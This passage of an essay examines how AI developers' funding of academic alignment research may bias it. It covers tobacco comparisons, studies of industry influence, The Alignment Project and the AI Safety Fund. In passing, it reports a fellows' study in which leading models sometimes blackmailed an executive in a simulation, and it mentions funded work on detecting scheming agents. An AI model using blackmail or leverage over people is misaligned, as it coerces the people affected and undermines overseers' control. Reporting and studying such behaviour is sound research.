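The best-known criticism of company funding for academic AI research compares it to tobacco companies' funding of academics. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) identifies four things tobacco companies gained from that funding: a responsible public image, influence over universities, influence over individual scientists' questions, and a supply of sympathetic experts. It argues that funding from technology companies, including OpenAI, can serve the same purposes.

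Their most relevant example is the Council for Tobacco Research, through which the industry paid for independent studies. In 1986 the council boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this was good science, but most of the money went to research that had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. The people who decided what to fund were usually lawyers, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. The motives behind the funding stayed hidden until litigation exposed them in 1998.

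Abdalla and Abdalla also cite a report in The Intercept that Eric Schmidt, who later co-funded the Fast Grants, received advice on which AI ethicists his private foundation should support. This is weak evidence of anything improper, because philanthropists routinely ask whom to fund. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academics. They think the influence works without intent, through repeated contact with a sponsor whose goals differ from the researcher's. They favor ending or severely restricting such relationships, because disclosure only tells readers that a conflict exists.

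Tech Policy Press' *Beware of OpenAI's Grantwashing on AI Harms* argues that company money can damage scientists' credibility even when their work is sound. The researchers who wrote it study harms from technology, and found that families who blame a company for a death refuse to talk to scientists it has paid. The article argues that courts and policymakers may also doubt a scientist's testimony over a payment as small as $5,000. Alignment researchers seldom need to interview bereaved families, but they do advise governments on how to regulate developers, and a past grant gives opponents an easy reason to dismiss them.

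### How strong is the evidence of bias?

The clearest evidence that funding affects conclusions comes from other industries. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research in which studies paid for entirely by industry were seven times as likely as studies with no industry money to reach favorable rather than unfavorable conclusions. It also cites evidence that drug trials tend to favor the company that supports them.

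Those figures may not apply to alignment research. A drug trial can determine whether a company may sell its product, while an alignment paper may test a training method on a small open model, with little effect on the sponsor's sales. The risk is greater when researchers rank the sponsor's models against its competitors', because the result could affect which model customers buy.

Social media companies offer a closer comparison. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) searched public records for past industry funding, collaboration or employment that authors could have disclosed. Half of the papers in top journals had such a tie, and most of these ties went undisclosed. Papers with ties were also less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. The ties may not have caused this difference, since companies may attract researchers who already preferred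 other subjects. Still, we would expect the same pattern if industry money mainly affected which questions researchers chose.

Researchers can also bias a result through the way they design a study. In the 2020 election project, leaving Meta's platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump. The p-value was 0.015, which would normally count as statistically significant, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for testing many outcomes, and the researchers did not count the effect as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's internal research on well-being had accepted anything below 0.1 as evidence of a benefit. The correction was defensible, because a study that tests many outcomes will find some effects by chance. But a company that uses a strict threshold for harms and a loose one for benefits will make its product look better than it is, without falsifying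 any data. Alignment researchers make similar choices when they decide which scenarios to test, which model judges the answers and what counts as misbehavior.

Most of the evidence on AI concerns how widespread industry funding is. Abdalla and Abdalla examined the CVs and websites of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. The table gives the share with ties to large technology companies among professors whose funding they could determine.

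| Professors | Direct funding from Big Tech | Any financial tie, including past jobs and student funding |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The largest figures, 88% and 97%, leave out the many professors whose funding is unknown. If none of those professors had received direct funding, the share for all computer science professors would fall from 52% to 29%. Critics often repeat the largest figures, and AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*, for example, cites them as shares of all faculty in AI and ethics at these universities. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely than other AI professors to have received direct funding, so the study gives little reason to think that companies singled them out. The study did not compare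 the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors.

Two later studies looked at the research itself. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by large technology companies are also more insular in what they cite and favor more recent work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that companies' safety research has an outsized influence, mostly through papers on model alignment and on testing models before release. Companies may be steering attention away from harms that appear once people use their products, or they may just be publishing most where they have the best models and the most compute.

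No study appears to have compared developer-funded and independent alignment research on the same question. The evidence is therefore good reason to worry about which questions developers fund, but little reason to discount a particular fellow's results.

### When the sponsor's own models look bad

Defenders of the fellowships can point to work that a sponsor intent on protecting its image would have blocked. Anthropic's fellows reported that leading models, including Claude, would sometimes blackmail an executive in a simulated company. According to Rumage, another group found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in smart contracts, programs that handle money on a blockchain.

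Mentors can also make this kind of work more likely, because some have watched unreleased models misbehave and know where to look. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a paper about research with human participants, several experts doubted the rigor and neutrality of industry research, and one funded students at universities partly for that reason. The paper also stresses the value of companies' data and skilled researchers.

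The blackmail study is evidence that Anthropic doesn't suppress everything unflattering, but it would be stronger evidence if Claude had been the only model to fail. Other developers' models failed too, so the results made the whole industry look bad and did little to hurt Anthropic's standing against its competitors. *Smokescreen* also warns that AI leaders who emphasize the risks of their technology may not have altruistic reasons. A model that seems dangerous also seems powerful, which can help a company attract investors.

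Nor can published papers show which studies nobody proposed. The number of damaging results that reach the public depends on every earlier step:

damaging results published = possible damaging studies × share proposed × share completed × share published

Suppose 40 feasible studies would embarrass a sponsor. Its mentors propose 10 of them, fellows complete eight, and the sponsor publishes all eight. The sponsor can truthfully say that it has never blocked a result. But its mentors never proposed the other 30, so even someone with access to every unpublished draft would find no sign of them.

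Sponsors could make independence easier to check. Anthropic could publish the full list of ideas its mentors pitch, and OpenAI could let an outside reviewer compare the proposals it rejected with those it funded. A reviewer would still miss ideas that applicants never submitted because they assumed OpenAI would not want them.

### The Alignment Project

Another way to limit a sponsor's control is to have someone else choose the research. The UK's AI Security Institute launched The Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, philanthropies and companies, including Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI's $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) was roughly a fifth of that. The institute does not appear to have published how much Anthropic gave.

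The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute's researchers shortlisted 101, and each shortlisted applicant then worked with one researcher for about three weeks on a full proposal. The institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that this researcher could not sit on the panel that reviewed the proposal, in case they favored work they had helped to write. A selection board made the final decisions and funded 60 projects.

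OpenAI wrote that its money did not influence the selection process and only allowed the fund to support more projects that had already passed review. This is believable because OpenAI announced its contribution months after applications closed, on the day the UK AI Security Institute named the winners. But the institute told applicants that "certain funders" might score proposals by additional methods, without naming those funders. A contributor may therefore have had some say over which projects received its money.

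The winners include projects that a mentor working for a developer would probably not have proposed. Economists at Yale and MIT are using theories of incentives and information to design rules for AI systems. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system with a component trained to act as little as possible on its own, while the leading developers are racing to sell agents that do more on their own.

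Bengio also sits on the fund's expert advisory board, which the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists in full. Other members include a research scientist at Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, but it is unclear whether they help choose individual projects. The institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. Experts with no ties to the developers or the applicants would be hard to find in such a small field.

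The table compares the fund's terms with those of a Fast Grant and an Anthropic fellowship.

| | Fast Grants | Anthropic fellowship | The Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the question | Researcher | Anthropic's mentors | Researcher |
| Who selects | OpenAI | Anthropic, with outside help | A review panel and selection board |
| Contact during the work | Email every quarter | Close supervision by Anthropic staff | Typically monthly calls with an institute researcher |
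| Publication | Expected | A goal of the program | Any limits decided case by case |
| Payment | In advance, sometimes year by year | Weekly stipend | Usually monthly, after the work |

A grantee of The Alignment Project is more independent of any one developer than a Fast Grant winner was, but has less freedom overall. The institute can end a grant or ask for part of the money back if a project fails without a good reason, and it rarely negotiates its terms. The fund is also less suited to newcomers, because doctoral students generally cannot lead an application unless their university employs them, and career changers are less likely to succeed without evidence of relevant work.

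In February, the UK AI Security Institute and the UK government both said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open in summer 2026. By August, the institute's page, *The Alignment Project*, listed applications as closed and described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

### The AI Safety Fund

Developers also pool money through the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic partners such as Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The four companies are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. At first, the Meridian Institute ran the fund independently, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

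That separation did not last. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum took over the fund. In December, the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. They included Apollo Research, for tools to detect AI agents that scheme against their users, and FAR.AI, for work on gaps in models' defenses. The calls for proposals went out in late 2024, when Meridian still ran the fund, so it is unclear which organization chose the recipients.

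No single company controls the AI Safety Fund, but an association of developers now does. This protects grantees when one company wants to suppress criticism of its own model, because its competitors have no reason to help. It offers less protection when all the developers would dislike a result, such as evidence for an expensive new regulation. The Council for Tobacco Research also combined money from competing companies and had distinguished scientists as advisers, yet it served the industry's shared interests. There is no sign that the association has turned down research to protect its members, but it could do so without any one company insisting.

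The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks" in safety and security. This could produce useful results quickly, but the developers' own association decides which bottlenecks are urgent.

### What pooling leaves unsolved

A pooled fund, unlike the Superalignment team, can survive a change of strategy at one company. If OpenAI had never joined The Alignment Project, the fund would have had about £5.6 million less, enough for 12 projects of average size, but it could still have funded the other 48.

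Research that a developer funds through an intermediary still depends partly on industry money. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that this arrangement recreates the same dependency "at one remove" and deserves as much caution as a direct payment. The paper is about organizations that would monitor AI companies for signs of losing control of their systems. A strict rule makes sense for such a monitor, which might have to accuse its own funder, but less sense for an economist studying incentives in general, whose findings may not concern any particular company.

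Replacing companies with other funders would not remove every conflict of interest either. *Signals in the Noise* also warns about foundations with close ties to governments that have a strong interest in AI. The British government leads The Alignment Project, and its announcement presented alignment as a way to build public confidence in AI as it changes public services. Results that undermined that confidence might be as unwelcome to the government as to OpenAI.

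Pooled funding also doesn't give researchers everything a mentor at a developer can. The Alignment Project provides cloud computing, API credits and advice from the institute's staff, some of whom used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They can help with most questions about alignment, but they may not know what a developer has recently seen in a model it is still training. The institute says its staff have priority access to leading models. It has not promised the same to grantees, so a researcher who needs to examine an unreleased model still has to ask the company that built it.
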